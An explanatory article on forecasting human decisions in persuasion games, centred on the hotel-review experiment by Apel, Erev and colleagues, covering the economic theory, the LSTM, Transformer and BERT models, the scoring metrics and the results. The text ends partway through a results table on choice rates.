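# Predicting how people act on persuasive text, and what such predictions mean for manipulative AI

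## The prediction problem and the methods used on it

Researchers who study responses to persuasive text test how well a computer model can predict a person's choice from a message meant to influence it and the person's earlier choices. They take the situations from game theory and the prediction methods from machine learning. The subject matters to people who worry about manipulative AI because a party that can predict reactions can also pick the message it predicts will work best.

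In *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, Apel, Erev and colleagues (2020) had pairs of people play ten rounds of a simple game between a travel agent and a customer. In each round, the agent has seven reviews of a new hotel, each with the score its writer gave, and shows the customer the text of one review without its score. The customer then goes to the hotel or stays home. A customer who goes gains if the hotel turns out well and loses if it does not, while one who stays home neither gains nor loses. The agent earns a point whenever the customer goes, whatever the hotel is like.

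The agent is the sender, who chooses what to show. The customer is the receiver, and the review is the message. They play a persuasion game, in which a better-informed sender tries to get a receiver to take an action and their interests only partly agree. After each round, both learn what the customer chose and how the hotel turned out, so a history builds up over the rounds. The forecasting task divides the game into a prefix, the rounds already played, and a suffix, the rounds still to come. The model gets the reviews, choices and outcomes from the prefix, but only the reviews the customer will read in the suffix.

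With a prefix of four rounds, the model receives ten reviews, four choices and four outcomes, and must predict the six missing choices. It predicts round six without access to the customer's actual choice in round five. Apel and colleagues had it predict both the choice in each suffix round and the choice rate, which is the share of suffix rounds in which the customer goes. The customer wrote none of the text, so past choices are the only evidence about that particular customer.

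### What economics contributes

For decades, economists studied persuasion games in which the messages were numbers or abstract signals. Their models differ mainly in how far the sender can commit in advance to a way of reporting.

In cheap talk the sender has no commitment and can send any message, true or false, without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that such a sender reports, in effect, only a range in which the truth lies, and that communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT teaching slides, gives a rule for one simple case. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be too high by an amount *b*. The boundaries between ranges then satisfy *a*ₙ₊₁ = 2*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*. If *b* is 0.1, the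 sender can credibly convey at most whether the truth lies above or below 0.3; if *b* is 0.01, up to seven ranges are possible. The travel agent is a harder case, because the agent wants the customer to go regardless of the hotel. Wolitzky notes that when a sender always prefers the same one of two actions, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning) is uninformative, so the receiver has no reason to listen.

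*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender with full commitment, who designs a test in advance and must report the result honestly. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt, and a judge wants to reach the correct verdict and starts from a 30% probability of guilt. Without evidence, the judge always acquits. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It therefore points to guilt 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and half of the defendants it points to are guilty. At that probability the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that an indifferent judge convicts, so the conviction rate rises from zero to 60%. This happens even though the judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that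 the gain under full commitment is an upper bound on what a sender with less commitment can gain.

The travel agent fits neither model exactly, because the agent makes no binding promise but can only choose among seven reviews that guests really wrote. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, notes that economists use "persuasion" more narrowly than the hotel research does, for games in which a sender can withhold information but not lie. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, identify conditions under which such a sender, with a fixed preference over the receiver's actions, gains nothing from commitment. Researchers also still use the cheap-talk version. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses 3,180 yes-or-no decisions from people who played buyers against a language model in 20-round games.

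When play repeats, reputation can partly substitute for commitment. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a little uncertainty about a player's payoffs can make it worthwhile to build a reputation early, even in a game with a fixed end. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applied the idea to advice. A sender becomes credible through a run of accurate reports, and at some point may gain by exploiting that credibility. How well a good record substitutes for commitment depends on what receivers see of it. *Persuasion for the long run*, a journal article on repeated cheap talk, reports that coarse summaries of past accuracy can support even the Bayesian-persuasion outcome without loss of efficiency, whereas a full public record often requires inefficient periods of punishment. In the hotel game, the customer gets feedback after every round, and someone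 who has just had a bad stay may read the next glowing review differently, which is a reason to give a model the history as well as the text.

These theories mostly assume that receivers update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Real people depart from it systematically, as Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. One alternative they use is Grether's model, which raises the prior to a power α and the weight of the evidence to a power β, with both equal to 1 for a perfect Bayesian. Small departures can have large effects. If the judge in the prosecutor's ideal investigation slightly underweights evidence, with β = 0.9, a finding of guilt raises the judge's belief to about 48% instead of 50%. The judge then acquits everyone, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. Forecasting actual choices therefore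 requires learning from records of how people play.

### Three families of model

Researchers must convert a review's text into numbers before any model can learn from it. They either define features by hand, such as whether the review names a fault in the room, or use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the text. The families of models differ in how they handle the sequence of rounds.

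A classifier predicts a category ("go" or "stay home") and a regressor predicts a quantity, such as the choice rate. Both need a fixed list of features, but histories vary in length, so researchers must first compress each history. For their support vector machine, a standard method of this type, Apel and colleagues averaged each behavioural feature over the prefix, with weights that shrink by a fifth for each step back in time. A choice in round four then counts about twice as much as one in round one. They fixed this rate of decay for all receivers. Averaging also blurs which events followed which, so a refusal straight after a bad stay looks much like any other refusal unless researchers add a feature for it. For the suffix, Apel and colleagues used a plain average of the review features, which discards the order of the coming reviews.

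Sequence models process the rounds in order and carry a memory forward. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes the memory in these recurrent networks as a function of the previous memory and the new input, or *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). The same rounds in a different order therefore produce a different chain of updates. The networks also lean towards recent events, because older information has to survive every later update, so an early event can fade even if it mattered. The hotel study used a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose design helps it retain distant information, and over ten rounds the loss is probably small anyway.

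For each round, an attention model computes how relevant every other round is, turns those scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum. It keeps no running memory. Round nine can draw on round two in a single step, whereas a recurrent network needs seven. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, which relies on attention alone. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) notes that without position information, a Transformer treats a sequence and any reshuffling of it alike. Designers therefore add a code for position to each input. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine waves of different frequencies.

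A position code marks where a round stood, but the model still has to learn from data to give late rounds more weight. Hegazy, Mahoney and Erichson (2025), in *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting*, illustrate the difficulty with the flip-flop task, in which a model reads a string of instructions to store a digit, ignore a digit or recall the last one stored. Recurrent networks learn this easily. A small standard Transformer got about 85% right on test strings with long stretches to ignore. Accuracy rose to around 100% when the researchers made attention fade with distance along a power-law curve, but fell to about 75% with a widely used exponential fade, so the shape of the recency bias matters. This toy task supports only a modest inference about hotel customers, that a recurrent network starts with an advantage if recent rounds matter most and there are few games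 to learn from.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that trained Transformers favour the beginning and end of a long input and do worse with information in the middle. This is a drawback for a forecaster that feeds a long history to a language model, because the receiver could have lost trust in any round, including one in the middle.

### How forecasts are scored

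Accuracy is the share of choices a model predicts correctly. In Apel and colleagues' test games, about 73% of choices were "go" and the rest were "stay home". A majority baseline, which always predicts the most common choice, would therefore be about 73% accurate without using the reviews. But it would miss every refusal, the choice a sender would most want to foresee.

A model that predicts "stay home" 30 times and is right 15 times makes 15 false predictions of refusal and misses 12 of the 27 actual refusals, so its accuracy is also 73%. Macro F1 gives the two different scores. For each kind of choice, precision is the share of predictions of that choice that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores, so the rare choice counts as much as the common one.

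| Rule | Accuracy | F1, "go" | F1, "stay home" | Macro F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "go" | 73% | 84 | 0 | 42 | 0.50 |
| Random guess, "go" 73% of the time | about 61% | about 73 | about 27 | about 50 | 0.50 |
| Model that finds 15 refusals | 73% | 81 | 53 | 67 | 0.68 |

Random guessing scores about eight points higher than the majority rule on macro F1, although neither uses any information about the customer or the review. A score of 50 is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything from that information, even if the score is well above the majority baseline.

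The last column, AUC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen "go" a higher probability than a randomly chosen "stay home", with ties counting half. The example contains 73 × 27 = 1,971 such pairs, and a rule that treats everyone the same scores 0.5. AUC does not depend on the cutoff for predicting "go". It measures only how well the model ranks customers, so a model can have a high AUC and still badly overestimate how many will go.

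The usual measure for a quantity like the choice rate is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. If three customers have choice rates of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a forecast of 0.75 for all three has an RMSE of only about 0.20, even though it carries no information about how the customers differ. Apel and colleagues also sorted choice rates into four bins and computed macro F1 over the bins, because most of their participants behaved much like the average one.

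### Prediction, influence and harm

All these scores measure how well a model predicts a choice. Discussions of persuasive AI often confuse this with whether the message can change the choice and whether the receiver ends up worse off.

A customer who goes to every hotel is perfectly predictable, but reviews have no effect on them. Reviews can also have a large total effect when individual choices are hard to predict. Suppose a sender assigns two reviews at random, and 50% of readers go after one and 60% after the other. With a million customers per review, that is 100,000 extra bookings, yet the best available forecast for an individual is right only 55% of the time. Influence is the difference between what a person does after one message and what the same person would have done after another, and only one of the two happens. Records of ordinary play are an unreliable measure of influence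 because a sender may choose reviews based on what the customer did last time, so the customers who saw glowing reviews may differ from those who saw lukewarm ones. Random assignment removes that problem.

Measuring harm requires another comparison, between the receiver's results with the message and without it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor's investigation greatly changes the judge's verdicts, but the judge is right 70% of the time either with the investigation or by acquitting everyone without it. After the investigation, the judge convicts 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants, so a measure of harm to the receiver can miss harm to others. Influence can also help the receiver. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale and truthfully tells the buyer which is better. The chance of a purchase rises from one half to two thirds,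 and both sides gain.

The working definition of manipulation here is influence that bypasses or exploits the receiver's judgement instead of informing it. The hotel game records what the customer earned, so losses can be measured. But a loss does not prove manipulation, because a customer can also lose through bad luck after an honest review.

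## The hotel-review experiment: the game and how people played it

### Rules and payoffs

Apel and colleagues ran the game online between strangers, who kept the same partner and role for all ten rounds. The reviews came from the travel site Booking.com, and the sender saw them listed from lowest score to highest. Senders had two minutes to pick a review, and receivers had one minute to decide whether to go to the hotel. The computer then drew one of the seven scores, each equally likely. A receiver who went to the hotel earned the drawn score minus 8 points. Both players saw the drawn score even if the receiver stayed home.

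These are the ten hotels in the training data, numbered from worst to best. The last column is the mean score minus 8, which is a receiver's average gain from going.

| Hotel | The seven scores | Mean | Average gain from going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 3.3, 3.3, 3.8, 4.2, 5.8, 6.3 | 4.17 | −3.83 |
| 2 | 3.3, 3.3, 6.3, 7.9, 8.3, 8.3, 9.2 | 6.66 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 5, 5.8, 7.1, 7.5, 8.3, 8.8, 9.6 | 7.44 | −0.56 |
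| 4 | 5.4, 5.8, 7.1, 8.3, 9.2, 10, 10 | 7.97 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 5.8, 6.3, 7.5, 8.8, 8.8, 9.6, 10 | 8.11 | +0.11 |
| 6 | 5.4, 7.1, 7.5, 8.3, 10, 10, 10 | 8.33 | +0.33 |
| 7 | 6.3, 8.3, 8.8, 9.2, 10, 10, 10 | 8.94 | +0.94 |
| 8 | 7.9, 8.8, 9.2, 9.2, 9.6, 9.6, 10 | 9.19 | +1.19 |
| 9 | 9.2, 9.2, 9.6, 9.6, 9.6, 9.6, 10 | 9.54 | +1.54 |
| 10 | 9.6, 9.6, 9.6, 9.6, 10, 10, 10 | 9.77 | +1.77 |

Going to Hotel 5 is the right choice by only a small margin, and three of the seven possible draws lose points. Its reviews also vary widely. The sender could show the one from the guest who gave it 5.8 and complained about the smell of fresh paint and the price, or one from a guest who gave it 10 and called the whole trip perfect.

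Apel and colleagues set the cost at 8 so that a receiver who always went would roughly break even. On these hotels such a receiver earns 0.12 points on average over the whole game. A receiver who somehow knew the means would go to Hotels 5 to 10 and earn 5.88. Refusing only Hotel 1 already brings in 3.95, about two thirds of that. (*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023), on a later mobile-app version, also uses 8 as its threshold, because Booking.com counts a hotel rated 8 or higher as good.)

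Receivers knew from the instructions that the sender earned a point whenever they went to the hotel. The instructions described the message only as a "verbal estimation of the hotel's quality" and didn't mention that the sender would pick it from seven reviews, so receivers had to guess how selective the sender could be.

### Players and hotels

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. To show they had read the instructions, they had to type a given word into a comment box. Of the 3,548 people who signed up for the training data, 34% failed this check. Others left early or lost their place because their partner failed or left. At the end, receivers saw four reviews and had to mark the two they had read during the game. Apel and colleagues dropped any receiver who made more than one mistake, along with their partner. They kept 408 pairs,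 or 4,080 choices, for training. For the test data, they started with 1,504 people and kept 101 pairs, or 1,010 choices.

Only 23% of the first group and 13% of the second therefore appear in the data. The checks were reasonable, since a receiver who clicks without reading reveals little about how people respond to text. But they selected for careful readers, so reviews probably matter less to an average online customer than they did to these participants.

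The training pairs and the test pairs saw different sets of ten hotels, so a model has to predict responses to reviews that were not in its training data. Apel and colleagues matched each test hotel to a training hotel with similar scores, with means and medians at most 0.4 apart, so the mix of good and bad hotels is almost the same in both sets. Each set contains only 70 reviews, because every sender in a set saw the same ten hotels. The researchers randomised the order of the hotels for each pair.

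### How receivers chose

In the training data, receivers went to an average of 7.18 hotels out of ten, while the optimum was six. The median was 7 and the standard deviation 1.52, and 95.3% of receivers went at least half the time. They could tell something about quality from the text, since they went more often when the review they read had a higher hidden score.

Apel and colleagues relate the average to probability matching, the tendency to choose an option about as often as it is rewarded. They note that seven of the ten hotels had a mean and median above 8 or very close to it. This explanation fits less well if receivers matched the outcomes they saw, because only 44 of the 70 scores in the table are above 8. A receiver who matched the frequency of winning scores would go about 6.3 times in ten. Receivers went more often than that, so the senders' choice of reviews may have mattered.

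Receivers who accepted the same number of hotels could earn very different amounts. Someone who goes to the six good hotels and Hotel 4 earns 5.85 points on average, almost the maximum, but choosing Hotel 1 instead of Hotel 4 lowers that average to 2.05.

Receivers went to the hotel slightly less often as the game progressed. The order of the hotels was random, so the later hotels were no worse on average. Apel and colleagues suggest that receivers may have become better at reading the reviews or may have lost trust in the sender. Senders also changed which reviews they showed over the same rounds, and the average choice rate isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

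Receivers were also more likely to go to a hotel if they had gone in the previous round, and less likely if the score drawn in that round was high. Apel and colleagues conclude that the previous choice and its outcome directly influence the next choice, and they suggest that receivers who had just lost points wanted to win them back. Other explanations are possible. For example, some people go more often than others, so one "go" would tend to follow another even if no choice affected the next.

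Part of the effect of the drawn score may come from the design. Each hotel appeared only once, so a good hotel in one round left a worse set for the others. The other nine hotels have an average score of 7.82 if one round features Hotel 10, and 8.44 if it features Hotel 1. Receivers who responded only to the text would therefore go to the hotel a little less often after a high draw. This matters to a sender who wants to know whether a bad stay makes the next sale easier, but it hardly matters to a forecaster, because a pattern can help prediction whatever its cause.

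### How senders chose

Senders could not lie, but they could pick an unrepresentative review. Apel and colleagues measured how far they went with an exaggeration score:

exaggeration = (score of the chosen review − score closest to the hotel's mean) / (hotel's highest score − score closest to the hotel's mean)

For Hotel 5, whose mean is 8.11, the closest available score is 7.5 and the highest is 10. A sender who shows the 9.6 review has an exaggeration of (9.6 − 7.5) / (10 − 7.5) = 0.84. Showing the 7.5 review gives 0, showing a 10 gives 1, and showing anything below 7.5 gives a negative number. The measure is relative to the gap between the closest and highest scores, which makes it a little odd for the best hotels. At Hotel 10, showing a 10 instead of a 9.6 counts as full exaggeration, although a 10 overstates the mean by only 0.23 points.

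Senders exaggerated more on average as the ten rounds went on, and they exaggerated more about hotels that left them more room to do so. The growth over rounds fits the theory of reputation, but senders may simply have been learning that glowing reviews persuade people.

A laboratory experiment suggests that learning could be enough to change how people play, even when senders can't build a reputation with a particular receiver. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students play 30 rounds, with a new random partner each time. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The sender saw its colour and some balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. The letter A was much more common in the red urn. The sender then showed the receiver one or a few of the balls. The receiver stated the probability that the urn was red,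 and the sender earned more the higher that number was. In many versions of the game, senders became more selective over the session and receivers became more sceptical.

The version closest to the hotel game let the sender show one ball out of ten. With A worth 4 and D worth 1, the balls senders showed averaged 3.63, compared with 2.5 for a random pick. Receivers allowed for this selection, but not enough. Their stated probabilities averaged about 12 percentage points above the best possible response to what senders did. These receivers knew how many balls the sender could choose from. The hotel receivers had no such information, so they may have discounted glowing reviews even less, though neither experiment tests that.

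Farina and colleagues found that a minority of senders passed up the chance to mislead. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, and they earned less as a result. They made up 9% of senders when people could show three balls out of ten and 17% when people could show three out of fifty. If hotel senders differ in the same way, the same glowing review is stronger evidence of a good hotel from some senders than from others, and a receiver can learn which kind of sender they have only by playing more rounds.

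### The pooling equilibrium

In the 2022 journal version, Apel, Erev and colleagues also work out how fully strategic players would behave in a simplified game. The sender chooses, for all hotels at once, which of each hotel's seven scores to report. The receiver decides in advance which reported scores to accept. Nothing depends on earlier rounds, and the players value each hotel at its mean score.

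If several hotels share one reported score, the receiver can't tell them apart and should accept when their average is at least 8. For example, if the sender reports the same score for three hotels worth 9, 8.5 and 7, their average is about 8.17, so the receiver accepts all three. With honest reports, the sender would sell only two. The receiver still gains 0.5 points in total (1 + 0.5 − 1), which is better than refusing everything but worse than the 1.5 points from honest reports. The sender sells the bad hotel by grouping it with good ones, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example gets some innocent defendants convicted by grouping them with guilty ones.

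Apel and colleagues construct such an equilibrium for the real hotels. In the training set, the sender reports 9.2 for Hotels 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9, which average 8.46, and 9.6 for Hotels 3, 5 and 10, which average 8.44. The sender reports 8.3 for Hotel 6, which is worth accepting by itself. The receiver accepts every score above 8, so the sender sells nine hotels. The sender cannot sell Hotel 1 because its best score is 6.3. Even if the sender reported 6.3 for every hotel that has that score, the group would average only 6.97.

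Always showing the best review would do worse against a receiver who had worked all this out. Only Hotel 2 would have a reported score of 9.2, and only Hotel 3 a 9.6, so the receiver could identify both. The sender would sell the other seven hotels, whose best score is 10. To sell nine, the sender must sometimes show a less flattering review of a good hotel, so that the receiver can't tell it from a bad hotel with the same reported score.

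In what Apel and colleagues call the full pooling equilibrium, the sender shows a score above 8 whenever the hotel has one, and the receiver accepts whenever the score is above 8. In the training set, the receiver then earns 3.95 points on average, compared with 5.88 under honest reports and 0 from always staying home. The sender's influence leaves the receiver almost two points worse off than honest reports would, but still better off than never visiting a hotel.

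The calculation assumes that the receiver knows the set of hotels and the sender's strategy, but the real receivers knew neither. They accepted 7.18 times on average, which is between the six acceptances under honest reporting and the nine under full pooling, and somewhat closer to six.

### Words compared with numbers

To see whether language mattered, Apel and colleagues added a version with no text. The sender saw seven scores and sent one of them, and the rest of the game stayed the same. Only 60 pairs took part, because the researchers did not plan to train models on these data.

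Both senders and receivers came closer to full pooling with words than with numbers. Hotels 2 and 3 are the clearest test for senders, since both are bad hotels with some scores above 8. For these hotels, senders who worked only with numbers chose a score above 8 less often than senders who worked with reviews. Receivers who saw only numbers accepted offers with scores below 8 more often than receivers who read reviews with such scores (*t*(466) = 2.68, *p* = 0.007). Acceptance rates for scores above 8 also differed (*t*(466) = 2.21, *p* = 0.027). Both differences are significant at conventional levels, but the second is not a strong result, and both tests compare groups of 60 and 408 receivers. The number-only game was also added separately, so differences between the two groups of recruits could have contributed.

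Receivers often accepted offers when the review's hidden score was between 7 and 8. Apel and colleagues suggest that the reviews were vague, so receivers may have read them as more positive than their scores. Another version of the game supports this explanation: when senders sent the score along with the review, receivers accepted fewer offers in that range.

Vagueness does not explain the main finding, though. Under full pooling, receivers should refuse anything below 8, so accepting a vague 7.5 departs from the equilibrium. Vagueness also does not explain what senders did. In another version, senders read the reviews and scores but sent only a number, so their messages were as precise as in the number-only game. About 85% of them still chose a score above 8 for Hotels 2 and 3, almost the same as when they sent text. Reading the reviews seems to have changed senders' behaviour. Perhaps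 a real guest's enthusiasm makes it feel fair to pass on a high score, but the experiment did not test that.

Apel and colleagues take the result to show that people behave more "rationally" with language. That is true only in the sense that they play closer to this equilibrium, which need not mean they make better decisions. Senders who saw only numbers exaggerated less at the bad hotels. If they also sometimes reported a typical score for a good hotel, such as 7.5 for Hotel 5, then accepting a score below 8 was sometimes correct. The narrower, more useful finding is that senders who could read the reviews were more willing to present a bad hotel as a good one.

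### Limits of the design

The sender in this game can only choose among seven texts that strangers wrote for other purposes. This makes the data easier to analyse, since researchers know every message the sender could have sent. But it also means the sender can tailor the message only through that choice, whereas a real travel agent or a chatbot can invent a claim, answer an objection or rewrite a message for a particular customer.

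The stakes were small. Players received $2.50 for about 15 minutes and could win a $1 bonus, with a probability equal to their share of the maximum possible points. One more sale was therefore worth 10 cents to a sender on average. Receivers began with 18.2 points. If that balance counts towards the maximum, the most a receiver could reach in the training set was 35 points, and the difference between perfect play and always going to the hotel was worth about 16 cents. People may read more carefully, or trust less, when they spend their own money on a holiday. Apel and colleagues acknowledge that people can behave differently in experiments and in the field, and they leave testing whether their results carry over for later work.

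Receivers also could not switch to another agent or look up the hotel elsewhere. No group of receivers played without messages or with reviews assigned at random, so researchers can use the records to test forecasts but not to measure influence directly.

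## The hotel-review experiment: three kinds of model compared

### The two prediction tasks

Apel and colleagues compared their models on every possible prefix, from no rounds to nine. For a prefix of *p* rounds, the input is

(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₚ, *s*₁, …, *s*ₚ)

Here *r*ₜ is the text of the review the receiver read in round *t*, *a*ₜ is the choice (1 for going, 0 for staying home) and *s*ₜ is the score the computer then drew. The model must predict either each missing choice or their average:

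choice rate = (*a*ₚ₊₁ + … + *a*₁₀) / (10 − *p*)

Each game provides ten heavily overlapping examples, one for each prefix length. An empty prefix leaves ten choices to predict, a one-round prefix leaves nine, and so on, for a total of 55 predictions about ten choices. The choice in round ten counts ten times and the choice in round one only once. The 101 test games therefore produce 5,555 predictions about only 1,010 choices by 101 people, so the results are less certain than they would be with 5,555 independent predictions.

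### How the researchers described each round

For each prefix round, Apel and colleagues recorded eight yes-or-no features of the receiver's behaviour. One is the receiver's choice, and three mark whether the drawn score was below 3, between 3 and 5, or above 8. The other four combine choice and outcome: the receiver went and lost points, went and gained, stayed home and avoided a loss, or stayed home and missed a gain. The researchers left out information only the sender knew, such as the score behind the review.

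The models could learn from these features that a receiver had lost, but usually not by how much. A receiver who goes and draws a 5.4 loses 2.6 points, while one who draws a 7.9 loses 0.1, but both rounds produce the same eight values. In the training hotels, 18 of the 26 losing scores lie between 5 and 8, where the features don't distinguish one score from another.

The 42 hand-crafted text features are also yes-or-no questions. Booking.com reviews have a positive part and a negative part, and most of the features concern one or the other.

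| What the features describe | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the positive part | 10 | location, staff, view |
| Wording and length of the positive part | 9 | strongest words of praise; a sentence recommending the hotel |
| Topics in the negative part | 8 | price, room, air conditioning |
| Wording and length of the negative part | 9 | an explicit statement that nothing was bad; under 100 characters |
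| The review as a whole | 6 | written as a list; positive part comes first |

Three graduate students read the training reviews, picked out the words that express praise or criticism, and sorted them into three levels of intensity. "Clean" and "quiet" are mild praise, "great" is stronger, and "perfect" and "amazing" are the strongest. People also labelled the topics in the training reviews. The researchers trained a classifier to label the topics in the test reviews, and it was 96% accurate.

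As an alternative to these features, Apel and colleagues used embeddings from BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. BERT turns each review into 768 numbers. They did not adjust BERT to the hotel task.

### The models

The support vector machine predicted only the choice rate. It worked from weighted averages over the prefix. For a behavioural feature with value *b*ₜ in round *t*, the formula is

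average = (1/*p*) × Σ 0.8ᵖ⁺¹⁻ᵗ × *b*ₜ

Suppose a receiver has played four rounds and lost points in rounds 2 and 4. The feature "went and lost" has the values 0, 1, 0, 1. Round 2 contributes 0.8³ = 0.512 and round 4 contributes 0.8, so the average is 1.312 / 4 = 0.328. If the losses had come in rounds 1 and 3 instead, the average would be 0.262. For text features, the researchers used 0.9 instead of 0.8, so old reviews lose weight more slowly than old behaviour. They chose both numbers by trying different values on development data.

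The formula divides by the number of rounds instead of the sum of the weights, so its result depends on the length of the prefix, a drawback that Apel and colleagues do not discuss. For a receiver who has lost every round so far, it gives 0.8 after one round, 0.59 after four and 0.38 after nine. The support vector machine could in principle work out the length from other features, because the four features that combine choice and outcome always add up to the total weight. But it would have to learn this correction from the data, which makes the task harder for a model that later performed poorly.

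The LSTM received text and behavioural features for each prefix round and only text features for each suffix round. Apel and colleagues built three versions. The per-round LSTM predicts a choice at each suffix round. The choice-rate LSTM combines its internal states for all the suffix rounds and outputs a single number. The joint LSTM (LSTM-TRCR) does both.

They built the same three versions of the Transformer and treated the problem as a kind of translation. An encoder processes the prefix, and a decoder uses the result and the suffix reviews to make the predictions. The encoder needs at least one round as input, so they left out the examples with an empty prefix.

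In training, a model adjusts itself to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. The joint models minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

loss = α × (*ŷ* − *y*)² + β × *C* + γ × (*ŷ* − *m*)²

The actual choice rate is *y*, and the model's forecast is *ŷ*. *C* is the average cross-entropy of the per-round predictions, which penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to what the receiver actually did. The last term compares *ŷ* with *m*, the average of the model's own per-round predictions, and so pushes the two halves of the model to agree, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model predicts "go" in four of six suffix rounds, so *m* is 0.67, but forecasts a choice rate of 0.8. If the receiver actually goes in three of the six rounds, *y* is 0.5. The first term is then (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, and the last is (0.8 − 0.67)², or about 0.02.

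To choose settings such as the number of layers, the researchers divided the 408 training games into six groups of 68. They trained each model six times, each time on five groups, and used the remaining group to pick the settings with the lowest error on the choice rate. They then ran all six versions on the test games and averaged the scores. They used choice-rate error to select even the per-round models, which they later compared on accuracy and macro F1.

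### Results for each choice

All the models in this table used text and behaviour. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by macro F1.

| Model | Hand-crafted features | BERT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint LSTM | 76.9 / 70.5 | 62.6 / 51.5 | 71.8 / 61.2 |
| Per-round LSTM | 76.5 / 70.0 | 61.3 / 51.8 | 70.2 / 60.0 |
| Joint Transformer | 76.2 / 65.5 | 73.3 / 42.3 | 73.3 / 42.3 |
| Per-round Transformer | 75.3 / 60.1 | 73.3 / 42.3 | 73.3 / 42.3 |

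The majority baseline scored 73.3 and 42.3. Random guessing in proportion to the training choices scored 59.8 and 50.

With hand-crafted features, the joint LSTM was the best model on both measures, but it was only 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the majority baseline. The gain is much clearer for refusals. The LSTM's F1 score was 56.7 for "stay home" and 84.2 for "go", compared with 0 and 84.6 for the baseline. These figures imply that over 100 choices, about 27 of them refusals, a sender who relied on the model would be correctly warned of about 15 refusals, get no warning of the other 12, and receive about 12 false warnings.

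The Transformers were close behind on accuracy and further behind on macro F1, because they predicted refusals less well. To check whether these differences could be due to chance, Apel and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the cases where one is right and the other wrong. They ran it separately for each of the six training runs and corrected for the number of tests. The joint LSTM's lead over each of the two Transformers with hand-crafted features was significant in three of the six runs, and its lead over the per-round LSTM in four. The difference between the joint LSTM and every other model in the table was significant in five or six runs. Three of the four models with hand-crafted features beat both baselines significantly in five runs, but the fourth, the per-round Transformer, did so in only two.

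So the study gives good evidence that a model with suitable text features can beat the baselines, and weaker evidence that the LSTM is better than the Transformer. These counts probably overstate the evidence. All six runs used the same test games, and any two shared most of their training games, so the runs are not independent. McNemar's test also assumes independent cases, but the predictions come in clusters from 101 people.

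### Why the BERT embeddings did badly

With BERT embeddings, the Transformers predicted "go" every time, so their scores are identical to the majority baseline. The LSTMs predicted some refusals, but most of those predictions were wrong, and their macro F1 of about 52 is barely above random guessing. The Transformers' accuracy is about 11 points higher than the LSTMs', but their macro F1 is about nine points lower.

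Apel and colleagues suggest that BERT may not capture the high-level meaning that people had encoded in the hand-crafted features. Their own results point at least partly to another explanation. Adding BERT's embeddings to the 42 hand-crafted features lowered the joint LSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 71.8%. Missing information can't explain this drop, because the model still had all the hand-crafted features. More likely, the models had too many inputs for the amount of data. The training set contains only 70 different reviews, and each embedding has 768 numbers, so a network can easily learn to recognise individual reviews instead of learning what makes a review persuasive. Recognising them doesn't help with the test hotels, whose reviews are all new.

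The topic classifier is further evidence that BERT can represent these features. Apel and colleagues built it by training the whole BERT model to recognise topics, and it labelled the test reviews almost perfectly. The unadjusted embeddings, however, did not present this information in a form that a small network could learn to use from 340 games. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (2021) later adjusted BERT during training on the same games. An LSTM using this adjusted BERT reached 80.8% accuracy on a somewhat easier task, compared with 82.4% for an LSTM using hand-crafted features.

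The gap remained, though, and it also appeared in a much larger dataset. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, which used over a thousand hotels, found that hand-crafted features worked better than embeddings from BERT or GPT-4. Hand-crafted features probably have an advantage when there are few people to learn from, because their designers have already decided which differences between reviews matter.

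The experiment compared tools from 2020, when BERT was a standard choice and researchers used it to supply numbers to another model. Researchers now also use large language models to make the prediction directly. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, for example, gave such models the history of a game and read off the probability of each possible answer, with no hand-crafted features. The failure of BERT embeddings in the hotel game is therefore weak evidence about how well large language models predict people.

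### Results for the choice rate

The next table shows how well the models with hand-crafted features predicted the choice rate. The error is the RMSE in percentage points. The last column is macro F1 over four bins: below 25%, 25 to 50%, 50 to 75%, and 75% or more.

| Model or rule | Error | Macro F1 over bins |
|---|---|---|
| Choice-rate LSTM | 24.6 | 34.5 |
| Per-round LSTM | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Joint LSTM | 29.7 | 31.7 |
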